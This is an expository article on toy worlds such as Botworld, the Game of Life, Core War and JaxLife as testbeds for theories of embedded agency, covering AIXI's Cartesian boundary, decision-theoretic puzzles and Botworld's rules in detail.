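# Toy grid worlds as testbeds for theories of embedded agents

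## What an embedded agent is, and what toy worlds are built to do

An embedded agent is an agent whose computation is a process inside the environment it acts on. A person is an embedded agent, and so is a warehouse robot, whose program is stored on a chip in the warehouse, where people can copy or study it and water can damage it. Much of the mathematics of rational choice instead describes an agent that stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it. The real world is too complicated to write down in full, so some researchers who want a theory of embedded agents work in toy worlds. These are small deterministic grids, simulated on an ordinary computer, in which robots carry computers and one set of rules governs the robots, their computers and everything around them. The main example is Botworld, which dates from 2014 and was designed in response to a particular picture of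 what an agent is, described below.

### The agent outside the world

In the usual picture, the agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. Its policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far. If the agent knew exactly how the environment responds to every sequence of actions, it could find the best policy by search, at least for a finite number of cycles.

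AIXI is an ideal agent for the case in which it does not know. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defined it as an agent that keeps every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives the simpler ones more weight and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. For an agent that lives for *m* cycles, the action in cycle *k* is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

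The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and *q* is a program of length ℓ(*q*) in bits. The last sum includes every program that, when given the actions *a*, prints exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*. Each such program is a hypothesis about the environment and has weight 2 to the power of −ℓ(*q*), so a 10-bit program weighs eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The agent learns only by dropping programs that contradict the history so far. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima handle planning. The sums average over observations and rewards, which the agent does not control, and the maxima select the best action at each step. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits the parts to Ockham (prefer the simple hypothesis), Epicurus (discard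 no hypothesis that fits), Bayes and Bellman, among others.

No computer can run AIXI, because the last sum ranges over infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will ever finish printing. Hutter therefore built AIXItl, a computable version that considers only candidate policies written as programs of length at most *l* and run for at most time *t* per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and Hutter admits only programs for which a proof of bounded length shows that the estimate is never too high. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the admitted programs and performs the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good, measured by these proven estimates, as any program within the same limits that has such a proof. Its computing time per cycle is of the order of *t*·2^*l*. Even at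 a length of 100 bits, the second factor is about 10^30, and Hutter thought a direct implementation possible, at best, in toy environments.

Hutter's formal model treats agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write on tapes. They share one tape for actions and one for observations and rewards, and each has a work tape that the other cannot reach. This assumed separation between agent and environment, crossed only by inputs and outputs, is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who took mind and body to be different substances. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but never supposes that the game is simulating him.

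Because the agent's work tape is private, nothing in the environment can read its program, so reward can depend only on what the agent does, not on how it chose to do it. Nothing in the environment can write on the tape either, so the agent keeps the same policy for the whole run. The agent can think for any length of time without penalty, because the environment waits for its next action. The agent may also be larger than its world. AIXI is larger than every world it considers, since it is uncomputable and they are computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses, so any guarantee that assumes it is among them does not apply.

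The standard example of the damage, mentioned in *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI*, is that AIXI might drop an anvil on itself. Every hypothesis in the formula is a program that keeps accepting actions and returning observations, so none of them describes the end of the agent's own computation. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a program can output zero reward forever after a certain action, and an agent that maximises reward would avoid that action much as it would avoid death. The agent's problem is that it lacks evidence about what would destroy it. Hutter considers a robot whose parts wear out. Falling rewards would teach it to maintain itself, but a battery that works perfectly until it is empty gives no such warning, so he concludes that the robot needs some built-in ability to survive. The case where something else reads the agent's program looks harder to fix, because the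 payoff then depends on which program is running, and no action in the formula represents that. The Botworld researchers later built a game around this case.

One obvious repair is to predict the agent's actions by the same rules as everything else, but this alone evidently isn't enough to put the agent inside the world. Wyeth and Hutter studied this approach, called joint AIXI, in an environment where the agent's reward is whatever bit it outputs. They proved that for some sequences of actions the joint predictor never settles on this pattern, which a human would spot at once. The predictor does learn every deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, so nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever cause this failure.

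### Four difficulties

The usual breakdown of the problem comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but the paper lists four overlapping areas in which a theory of Emmy is missing.

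Decision theory, the first of these, concerns what it means to choose when the choice is a fact about the world. Suppose Emmy cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. She should take the ten. But if she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will, the probability that she takes the five is zero, and calculating her expected payoff conditional on taking it requires dividing by zero.

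Agents that reason by proof can do worse and take the five. Suppose an agent searches for a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If it finds one it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If a proof exists, the agent takes the five and gets five, so the first half of the sentence is true. It does not take the ten, and in logic an if-sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove that a proof of a sentence would make the sentence true, it can prove the sentence itself. So the proof does exist, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking does not prevent the mistake,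 and a little uncertainty often doesn't either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it is in this situation can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

Emmy also cannot hold a complete model of her world in her head. Her head is part of that world, so a complete model would have to include itself along with everything else, and it would not fit. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from a collection of complete possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Because Emmy cannot store even one complete world, the true one is never in her collection, and several of the theory's guarantees no longer hold.

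Robust delegation is like the problem facing a retired couple who hand their savings to a financial adviser. Beforehand they have all the power, since they decide whom to hire. Afterwards the adviser has most of it, because the adviser understands the investments and they do not. An agent that builds a more capable successor is in the couple's position, and so is an agent that rewrites its own program, with its later self as the adviser. Proof is a natural way to establish trust, but Löb's theorem again limits what it can do, because an agent cannot consistently trust every conclusion of a reasoning system more powerful than its own. This limit is known as the Löbian obstacle.

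An agent's own parts can also work against its goals, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment. For example, sales staff paid by commission may sign contracts that lose the company money. The sales department is competently pursuing a goal that resembles the company's but differs from it. An agent runs this risk knowingly when it sets up a part of itself to pursue a subgoal. It can also run the risk by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of programs may turn up one that pursues a goal of its own.

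An agent with a private work tape avoids most of the four difficulties, because nobody else runs a copy of its program, its models can be as large as necessary, and it has no successor. All four arise once the agent is one object among others in its world, and a toy world can meet that condition without modeling physics.

### Botworld

Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that advances in discrete steps. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. The best-known cellular automaton, Conway's Game of Life, has only two states per cell, but Botworld's cells can hold items and robots. Each robot contains a small computer with a program in it, and other robots can read that program or take the robot apart.

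Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote Botworld in 2014, when both had recently joined MIRI. MIRI released it as a technical report, "Botworld 1.0", written as a literate Haskell file, which explains the rules in prose and is also a Haskell program that runs them. Soares and Fallenstein objected to the usual picture for the reason given above. An agent of AIXI's type has no model of itself as part of its environment, so it could not make sense of, for instance, heat causing errors in its memory.

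Soares and Fallenstein named three existing alternatives to that picture, which Botworld should help to make concrete. In the most extreme version of Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Vladimir Slepnev's models of updateless decision theory place the agent's program inside the program that represents the world, and the agent decides by proving what the world program would return for each possible action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's tiling agents build successors that reason by the same standards as they do, and the theory concerns when an agent can justify trusting its successors.

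Theories of embedded agents are hard to understand, and they differ greatly from their Cartesian counterparts. Wyeth and Hutter grant that Orseau and Ring's extreme model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it is so general and assumes so little. In a toy world with a dozen cells and a known rule, one can at least ask what a robot following a given theory would do next.

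MIRI's announcement of Botworld describes three intended uses. Researchers can write decision problems in which the Cartesian boundary matters, such as one where another robot reads the agent's program, simulates it and acts on the result. They can also program agents and run them, which tests a proposed design on awkward cases that might never come up on paper. Finally, Botworld should make obstacles visible to other people, who can look at a specific starting grid and a specific failure instead of an abstract argument about self-reference.

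Readers of the Botworld announcement asked what they were supposed to do with it, and some suggested programming contests. Soares replied in *Exploring Botworld* that he and Fallenstein wanted it for studying what he called edge cases, such as an agent that has its source code read or spreads itself over several machines, and not for contests. They expected most of their own work to put complicated agents into very simple games. When a theory ran into trouble, they would use Botworld to look for the smallest example that still showed the problem. Soares said they had no plans to make it more than an explanatory tool.

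## Choosing what the world is made of

The designer of a toy world has to decide early on how small its basic parts are and whether "agent" is one of them. In Conway's Game of Life, the basic parts are cells, so an agent would have to be an enormous pattern of them, whereas Botworld has robots built into its rules. Small, uniform parts suit a theory of embedded agents because the rules then draw no Cartesian boundary between an agent and its environment. An agent's thinking consists of changes in the cells, so anything that disturbs the cells can disturb the thinking. The drawback is that decision problems involve agents, choices and payoffs, and someone has to build these from the world's basic parts.

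Two older worlds fall between these extremes. Core War, a game from 1984, has short programs fight inside the memory of a simulated computer. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, programs copy themselves in a shared memory and compete for processor time.

| World | Basic parts | Where computation happens | What one agent can do to another's program | Writing a dilemma by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
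| Game of Life | Cells that are on or off | In large patterns of cells | Damage it by sending other patterns into it | Possible in principle, far too laborious in practice |
| Core War | Memory slots, each with one instruction | In the shared memory | Read it, overwrite it or execute it | Programs are easy to write, but survival is the only payoff |
| Tierra | Machine code in a shared memory | In the shared memory | Live off it as a parasite | Hard, because programs compete only to reproduce |
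| Botworld | Squares, items and robots | In a register machine inside each robot | Read it, destroy the robot or build a new one | Manageable, because the designer places the robots and sets the items' values |

### Finding an agent in the Game of Life

In Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Otherwise it is off at the next step. These rules produce moving patterns, the simplest of which is the glider, a group of five "on" cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. *Implementation of Logical Functions in the Game of Life* describes a larger pattern, a glider gun, that emits a new glider every 30 steps. Enthusiasts have also built clocks, wires and logic gates in Life, all of which are "just patterns of bits", as Wolfram points out in *What Can We Learn about Engineering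 & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*. Life can run any program if it has enough space.

The rules of Life don't mark where such a device begins and ends, so before anyone can ask what an agent in Life knows or does, they have to say which cells make it up. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, worked this out for the glider in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). He built on the work of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it consists of processes that keep regenerating the components on which those processes depend. Their standard example is a living cell. Such a system exists as long as it has this organization, and its cognitive domain is the set of all interactions it can undergo without losing that organization.

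On this view, the five "on" cells are only part of a glider. Beer also counts the "off" cells around them, because the "on" cells change in the right way only if those cells are off. The glider has 16 possible states, which are the rotations and mirror images of two basic shapes. It is bordered by 24 cells, so its immediate surroundings can take 2^24, or 16,777,216, forms. Beer tried all of them on both shapes. One shape was destroyed at the next step in 99.57 per cent of cases and the other in 99.87 per cent. The surroundings that leave a glider intact fall into six classes, according to the change they cause. Some have no effect, while others reverse its direction of travel. Two surroundings in the same class turn a given glider into the same new state, so its later behaviour cannot depend on which of them it met.

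This is a remarkably complete account of what an object can register about its world, but the object has only five "on" cells. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul later wrote out the glider's full organization in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), and it took 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. A pattern that could choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill would be vastly larger, and a researcher would still have to know when it had stopped existing because, as Beer and colleagues observe, questions about a system's state or goals are meaningless once the system is gone.

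Beer's criterion is also too broad to define agents, since it only identifies individuals. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that Beer found it covers the block, a two-by-two square that never changes, and the blinker, a row of three cells that flips back and forth. Neither does anything that resembles choosing. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) generalizes Beer's cognitive domain into a definition of perception, under which an entity perceives nothing at a given step if it will not exist at the next.

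Alex Flint (2021) starts instead from what an agent would be able to do. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, he imagines a huge board on which a designer sets a small region and the rest is filled at random. In a newsletter summary posted under the article, the board is 10^30 cells on a side and the designer controls a corner of 10^20 by 10^20. Flint asks whether the designer could set that region so that the whole board eventually forms, say, a giant smiley face. Some random fillings might contain a rival pattern that works towards a different picture, so he suggests requiring success in only 99 per cent of them. He hypothesises that any pattern able to do this must work through perception, cognition and action that people would recognise as AI-like. If he is right, one could identify an agent by its influence, without including input and output channels in the definition.

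Several people who replied to Flint doubted this. Oscar Cunningham expected the random region to settle quickly into what Life enthusiasts call ash, small patterns that stand still or oscillate. A particular pattern of *n* cells appears at a given place with probability 1/2^*n*, so a random field of 10^120 cells should contain any pattern of up to about 398 cells, or roughly a 20-by-20 square. That is almost certainly too small for a rival agent. The difficulty is then to clear the ash. Nobody knew how to do this, although Dave Greene later reported that experiments up to October 2021 had made a cleaning mechanism look much more likely. If one exists, a designer can specify the whole procedure in advance, and the commenter itaibn0 concluded that the pattern would need little or no intelligence of its own.

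Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that real physics, unlike Life, is reversible and conserves energy. In a reversible world, a task like Flint's is impossible on average and can succeed only if the surroundings meet some condition, such as being mostly empty. So whether wide influence is a sign of agency seems to depend on the physics, and Life may be too easy a setting for testing the idea.

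### Programs that share a memory

The world of Core War is a computer's memory, so players can write programs without first building a computer out of cells. The memory is circular and typically has 8,000 slots, each holding one instruction in a simple language called Redcode. Players write programs called warriors, which the simulator loads at random places. Each warrior starts with one process, which is a pointer to the next slot to execute, and the simulator executes one instruction per warrior in turn. Code and data share the same slots, so any warrior can read, overwrite or execute any part of its opponent. The instruction DAT ends any process that reaches it, and the basic attack is to copy a DAT into the opponent's path. A warrior is out of the game when it has no processes left.

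Core War has hardly any Cartesian boundary, but it does not reward the kind of reasoning MIRI wanted to study. A reader who knew the game explained why when MIRI released Botworld: a short loop can alter a sizable part of the world in very little time, so complex analysis of an opponent never helps. The only useful analysis is a quick test of whether an opponent occupies a certain address.

A warrior can run a loop of three instructions that moves a target address forward by four slots, copies a DAT there and jumps back to the start. The loop drops one DAT every three turns, so after 6,000 turns it has hit every fourth slot of the memory. If the opposing warrior begins by reading 100 slots, at three turns per slot, the loop drops 100 DATs over 400 slots, a twentieth of the world, in that time. The opposing warrior may not even have found the loop by then. Simulating the loop would be worse,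 because both warriors get one instruction per turn and it takes several instructions to simulate one, so the simulation falls further behind every turn.

The critic proposed limiting how far a copying instruction can reach, or making it slower the further it reaches. If the limit were 100 slots, a bomber would need about 40 moves to reach an opponent on the far side of the memory. Another reader blamed crowding and suggested starting the agents very far apart, or creating a bottleneck in communication, energy or matter. An agent would then have time to study its opponent's code before the opponent could do any damage. Neither reader offered an experiment, but their reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Botworld already follows some of it, since a robot there can act only on what is in its own square, and its machine may execute many instructions for every action it takes. In Core War, by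 contrast, an instruction that analyses takes as much time as one that attacks.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about which strategies win. It describes warriors evolved using a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model proposes a change to an existing warrior, and the simulator runs the result against its opponents. The search keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, which stops it from settling too early on one approach. In each round, it looks for a warrior that can defeat the winners of all previous rounds. The score rewards both surviving and eliminating others. In a duel, two points are awarded at a steady rate over the length of the battle and split equally between the warriors still alive, so a warrior that eliminates its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the opponent gets 0.5.

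Without evolution, a warrior written by the model defeated 1.7 per cent of human-designed warriors on average. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a specialist against each of 294 human warriors. Together, the specialists defeated or tied 96.3 per cent of the human designs, but individually they averaged only 27.9 per cent. Further rounds against a growing list of opponents produced more general warriors, one of which defeated about 80 per cent of the human designs. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors also became more alike in how they fared against different opponents, though their code did not.

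The best warriors split into many processes and touched little of the memory. Having many processes is a good defence because an opponent has to stop all of them to eliminate the warrior. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over the most memory did best. Neither strategy requires information about the opponent, which fits the criticism from 2014, but the experiment did not test that criticism. Kumar and colleagues sorted the warriors by number of processes and memory use, so these results could not identify a warrior that analysed its opponent. They also limited warriors to 100 instructions, which leaves little room for such analysis.

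Knowing the opponent would be useful in Core War. Kumar and colleagues found many trios of warriors in which A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A, so a program that recognised which of the three it faced could switch to the strategy that wins. These cycles became 77 per cent rarer, but did not disappear, when each new warrior had to fight as many as ten earlier winners instead of only the latest. If the critic was right, warriors don't use such knowledge because it takes too long to get.

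Tierra used the same kind of shared memory for a different purpose. Self-replicating programs competed for processor time, and Kumar and colleagues note that parasites emerged among them, so programs can come to exploit one another without being designed to. Tierra is useful for watching evolution but poorly suited to posing a particular dilemma, because evolution writes the programs and only reproduction is at stake. A later system, Avida, rewarded its organisms for solving logic tasks but gave each one a private address space, which restores much of the boundary that a theory of embedded agents is meant to do without.

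### A wish list

*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, a forum post inspired by *Embedded Agency*, says such a world should be able to express the standard dilemmas, above all the choice between five and ten dollars. The post also lists the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program and the transparent Newcomb problem, in which a predictor gives the agent access to a full or an empty box depending on how it expects the agent to behave. The agent must also be able to discover its options and their payoffs from inside the world. The same program should have to handle many dilemmas, because a program that already contains the answer to one is trivial to write.

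The remaining requirements are more practical. Researchers must be able to score agents and swap one for another, so the post proposes placing money in the world and marking where an agent starts. The world's ordinary rules must allow for a reliable predictor, which the post calls Omega. The simulation should also run fast enough for an automatic search over programs.

Life can express all the dilemmas in principle, but according to the post it is too verbose for writing them by hand. It also has no money, and Beer's figures suggest how carefully a designer would have to shield an inserted agent from its surroundings. Core War comes close to meeting the post's criteria. Its programs are short and easy to swap, and a conditional jump lets a program act on whatever it finds at an address, but the only payoff is survival. Tierra has the same limitation, and its programs are not the researcher's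 own. Botworld does well on scoring, since a game's designer decides what each item is worth. It also does well on dilemmas, and according to the post it has versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game about whether to rely on a partner. The complaint against Botworld is that it is complicated.

The post therefore sketches a simpler world based on Core War. Each slot of a circular memory holds a value and records whether it is money and whether an agent's instruction pointer is there. Two new instructions jump depending on those records. Limiting relative jumps to about 100 slots might let Omega wall itself in.

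Omega is the hardest item on the list. A predictor inside the world cannot perfectly simulate a region that includes itself, so its predictions can be good but not perfect. It also needs more computing time than the agent, and the post considers giving it ten turns for each of the agent's. It must also run a copy of the agent's program without entering an endless loop or letting the copy escape and move the money. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* offers no solution to this, but suggests that Omega might have to be outside the world or in memory that only it can write to. Either change would restore part of the Cartesian boundary, but around the predictor instead of the agent. That may be harmless, because the theory being tested is about the agent, not Omega.

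Money causes a similar problem. A commenter objected that if agents collect dollars, the rules must already specify where an agent ends, which is part of what a theory of embedded agents should explain. One reply was that agents could paint money in their own colour, so the score would depend on the state of the world and not on who is holding what. Botworld goes some way towards this by scoring players on what any robot in their home square is carrying at the end of the game, even if it is not the robot they started with.

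The post also addresses the objection that marking where an agent starts skips the most interesting problem, which Beer and Flint worked on. It replies that other programs could copy and use the agent's code before the agent runs, leaving the agent to work out what had happened. This makes the dilemma harder, but the designer has still drawn the first boundary. The objection applies more strongly to Botworld, because its rules include robots from the start. Simplicity also carries a risk. According to the post, the most likely failure is that only automatic search finds successful agents and nobody can understand them. The evolved Core War warriors show some of this difficulty, since the language model added explanatory comments to their code and Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments may be false.

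### JaxLife: readable machines, unreadable agents

A world can contain programmable machines without giving anything in it access to its agents' own computation. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a simulation in which agents move over a landscape, eat, send messages, alter the terrain and reproduce. A neural network controls each agent, and a child receives a copy of its parent's network with small random changes. The landscape also contains robots, each with a program and a memory, and any message to a robot rewrites its program. Lu and colleagues showed that a row of robots can compute Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can carry out any computation given unlimited space. In runs of 65,536 timesteps with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents at one point built fertile diagonal strips across the land, and the robots helped increase food production.

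The robots' programs are part of this world, but the agents' networks appear not to be, although Lu and colleagues do not discuss this. None of the observations and actions they list lets anything read or change the weights of an agent's network, which stay fixed for the agent's lifetime. Other agents can send it messages, which reach it as inputs, or change the land it feeds on. The separation is not complete, because an agent that runs out of energy dies. Without additional rules, though, the world could not include a dilemma in which one agent reads another's network and rewards that agent for running a particular program. The robots could take part in something similar, but they are tools and have nothing to gain.

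An advantage of this arrangement is that evolution supplies the agents, so nobody has to program them. In Botworld, by contrast, the researcher has to write every robot's program, which is open to inspection.

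## Writing the rules of the world: one step of Botworld

Botworld's rules cover bodies, possessions, fights and the reading of programs. Soares (2014), in *Illiterate Botworld*, published them as bare Haskell code, without the explanatory text of the technical report. The central function takes a square and its eight neighbours and returns the square as it will be next. Applied to every square at once, it does the following:

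1. Read each robot's command from its memory.
2. Settle conflicts between commands and decide what each robot actually does.
3. Update the items on the ground and in the robots' possession.
4. Add robots that arrive from neighbouring squares and robots that others have just built.
5. Remove robots that left or fell apart.
6. Write an account of these events into the memory of every remaining robot.
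7. Run the robots' machines, which write the commands for the next step.

Botworld has the same neighbourhood as the Game of Life, which *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) calls uniformly local, but less information passes between squares. The function uses only whether a neighbouring square is a wall and which of its robots are moving into the current square. Robots cannot see into neighbouring squares, so information spreads only when a robot carries it. An enemy in a neighbouring square needs one step to arrive and another to attack. A designer can keep two robots unaware of each other, or give one of them time to compute, by placing them further apart.

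The rules contain no random numbers, so a starting grid has exactly one future. A robot can therefore, in principle, prove what will follow from a command, though the proof is not short. If dice settled fights, which would have been an obvious design, the robot would have to reason about probabilities. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes a robot that acts on proofs, each of which has to include an internal copy of Botworld. Any rule that makes the world richer therefore also gives such a robot more to reason about. Determinism also means that two robots with the same program and identical surroundings will always issue the same commands, so the designer can create a prisoner's dilemma between copies without adding anything to the rules.

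### Squares, robots and items

A cell is either a square or a wall. A square holds a list of robots and a list of items, and neither list has a maximum length, so robots never block each other's way. Walls are permanent because no command makes or removes one. The grid wraps around, joining left edge to right and top to bottom, so a designer who wants an enclosed world has to wall it in. In a grid one row high, each square is its own northern neighbour, so a robot that moves north ends the step where it started. It is still safe from attack during that step, as any moving robot is.

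Each robot consists of a frame, an inventory, a processor and a memory. The frame has a strength and a colour. The colour has no physical effect, but it helps others recognise the robot. The inventory is the list of items the robot carries. The processor has a speed, which is the number of ticks, or instructions, the robot's machine can execute in one step. The memory is a list of registers, each with its own size limit. The first register holds the program, the second the input and the third the output. Robots have no name, owner or serial number in the code, so two robots with the same four components are interchangeable.

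Items come in five kinds: cargo, shields, frames, processors and registers. The designer chooses the weight of each piece of cargo. A frame weighs 100, and a shield, a processor or a register weighs 1, regardless of how much the register can store. A robot can lift an item if its total load would not exceed its strength. A robot of strength 50 could carry 50 processors but not a single frame, so unless the designer makes robots very strong, they have to build where the frames are. The weight limit can also make a game difficult with only one robot, because choosing the most valuable load under a weight limit is the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in computer science, and the robot may not have enough ticks to solve it.

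No command makes an item out of nothing. Robots can turn parts into other robots and back again, and fights use up shields, but everything else remains in the world. Soares and Fallenstein made the supply of parts limit the size of an army, rather than letting robots copy themselves freely as programs do in Tierra. This gives robots a reason to compete for frames.

### Seven commands at once

In each step a robot can move in one of eight directions, lift an item, drop an item, inspect a robot, destroy a robot, build a robot, or pass. The rules take the command from the robot's output register and then empty the register. If the register held no valid command, the robot does nothing. The robot's machine wrote the command at the end of the previous step, so the robot acts without knowing what the others are doing in the same step.

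Unlike Core War, Botworld treats all commands as simultaneous. This removes the advantage of going first and suits games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each side chooses before seeing the other's choice. However, it also means the rules have to specify what happens when commands conflict.

If two robots try to lift the same item, both fail and the item stays on the ground. They also both fail if they try to build with the same part, or if one tries to lift a part that the other is building with. The rules don't break ties by strength or by order in the list, so a robot can deny an item to a rival by reaching for it at the same moment, though this uses up its own turn. This works only if the robot can lift the item. Suppose two robots of strength 10 reach for an item of weight 5, and one already carries a weight of 6. That robot would end up carrying 11, so the rules ignore its attempt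 and the other robot gets the item.

Two copies of a program in the same square can avoid repeatedly reaching for the same item and failing, because each robot's input starts with its position in the square's list of robots. The program can make the copy with the lower position lift the item while the other waits. Copies in separate squares with identical surroundings have the same position, so they cannot use it to act differently.

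A robot that moves out of a square escapes every attack on it in that step, and robots in its new square cannot attack it until the next step. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays where it is and the attacks count. If the rules instead settled attacks before movement, a robot without shields could never escape an enemy in its own square. A robot that changes squares every step is safe from attack, but it cannot lift, build or inspect anything. Attackers benefit from predicting when a target will stay put, which is one reason for a robot to read another's program.

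A robot's command still takes effect if the robot is destroyed in the same step. Two robots without shields that attack each other are both destroyed. A robot under fatal attack can still finish building a new robot, which survives its builder. If the destroyed robot was lifting an item, the item drops back to the ground with the rest of the robot's possessions.

### Two attackers and one shield

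Inspecting a robot counts as an attack, just as trying to destroy it does. If the attacks on a robot outnumber the shields in its inventory, they all succeed, and otherwise they all fail. Each attack also uses up one shield, as long as any are left.

Suppose robots A, B and C are in one square. C has four registers and carries one shield and one piece of cargo. A and B both try to destroy C. Because there are more attacks than shields, both attacks succeed. They use up the shield, and C falls apart into a frame, a processor and four empty registers. With the cargo, that leaves seven items on the ground. If A and B are both strong enough to lift the cargo and both try to in the next step, neither will get it.

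Other choices by the three robots lead to quite different results:

| A's command | B's command | C's command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy C | Pass | Pass | The attack fails, and C loses its shield |
| Destroy C | Destroy C | Pass | C falls apart |
| Destroy C | Inspect C | Pass | C falls apart, and B still receives a copy of its memory |
| Inspect C | Inspect C | Pass | A and B both receive C's memory, and C survives without its shield |
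| Destroy C | Destroy C | Move to an open square | Both attacks fail, and C keeps its shield |

With two shields, C would have survived both attempts to destroy it but would have entered the next step with none. If each shield had instead stopped one attack, the code would have had to choose which of the two attackers succeeded, and any fixed choice would have favoured one of them. The all-or-nothing rule avoids this and makes cooperation worthwhile. *Exploring Botworld* describes a stag hunt that relies on this rule, in which the stag has one shield and the hunters have so little time that they must strike together.

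Shields block friendly inspections as well as attacks. A robot that would gain from showing its program to another must therefore let its shields run out or put them down, which leaves it open to destruction by any robot in the square. Every robot in the square also sees that the inspection took place.

The code contains one apparent loophole. It counts a robot's shields before carrying out the robot's command, but removes the used ones afterwards. If a robot drops its only shield in the same step that one enemy attacks it, the shield blocks the attack and then lies undamaged on the ground. The robot can therefore reuse the shield if nobody else picks it up first.

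### Taking robots apart and building new ones

A destroyed robot leaves all its parts behind. The frame keeps its strength, the processor its speed and the registers their size limits, but the contents of the registers are erased. An attacker can therefore take the hardware but can't learn the program unless some robot inspects the victim in the same step, as B did in the table. If the contents survived, a robot could destroy an enemy first and read its program later.

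A robot builds another from items on the ground, selecting one frame, one processor, any number of registers and nothing else. The builder does not have to lift them, so even a weak robot can use a heavy frame. The build command also includes the new robot's starting memory, which the rules copy into the registers one by one. If the contents for a register don't fit, the rules leave it empty instead of storing part of them. The whole command has to fit in the builder's output register, so a robot that copies its program into another needs an output register larger than the program.

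The new robot starts with an empty inventory. Its machine runs in the step in which it is created, so it can act in the next step, and nobody can attack it before then. Its program can be the same as the builder's, an improved version or something completely different, and the rules don't restrict what it does afterwards. This allows games about delegation, in which a robot has to decide what kind of successor to trust with its goals.

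Botworld has no command for overwriting the program of a working robot. To take over an enemy, a robot has to destroy it in one step and rebuild it in the next. In between, any other robot can spoil the attempt by reaching for one of the parts, and even a rival too weak to lift the frame can reach for the processor. A direct overwriting command would have been simpler to use, but it would have made taking over an enemy as easy as attacking it. A robot can change its own program without a command, because its machine can write to the register that holds the program.

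### What a robot is told

Before the machines run, every robot in the square receives almost the same account of the step. The account lists all the robots involved, including those that left, arrived, were destroyed or were created, with the frame and inventory of each. It also gives each robot's action and sorts the items into those that nobody touched, those that robots dropped and those that fell from destroyed robots. From this a robot can work out the order of the robots and items in the next step. It needs this order because commands refer to their targets by position in a list, and positions shift when a robot leaves or is destroyed.

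The shared account omits processors and memories. Anyone can see that a robot is strong, carries two shields and has just built another robot. They can also see which parts it used, but not which program it installed. A robot's input also omits its own speed, which it can learn by inspecting itself, although its own shields may block the attempt.

Two pieces of information go only to the robot that acted: the result of an inspection and a signal that its last command was invalid. An inspection reveals the target's processor speed, the number of its registers, and the limit and contents of each register. Other robots see an invalid command as a pass, so at first they can't distinguish a robot with a broken program from one that is waiting.

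Inspection is a command in Botworld, so reading another robot's program takes a turn, the other robot can prevent it, and everybody notices. If the designers had instead published every program to everyone in the square, robots would have known each other's programs without spending a turn, and no game could have depended on whether a robot chose to look. Without any inspection, a robot's program would have been as private as AIXI's work tape.

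### Reading a program before it runs

The timing of an inspection matters for prediction, and the code specifies it. The function `takeOutput` first collects the commands and empties the output registers. An inspection returns a copy of the target as it is at that point, before `runMachine` runs the target's program for the current step. *Exploring Botworld* reports that version 1.1 made this order easier to see by splitting each step into an environment phase, which includes inspections, and a computation phase, without changing how the world works.

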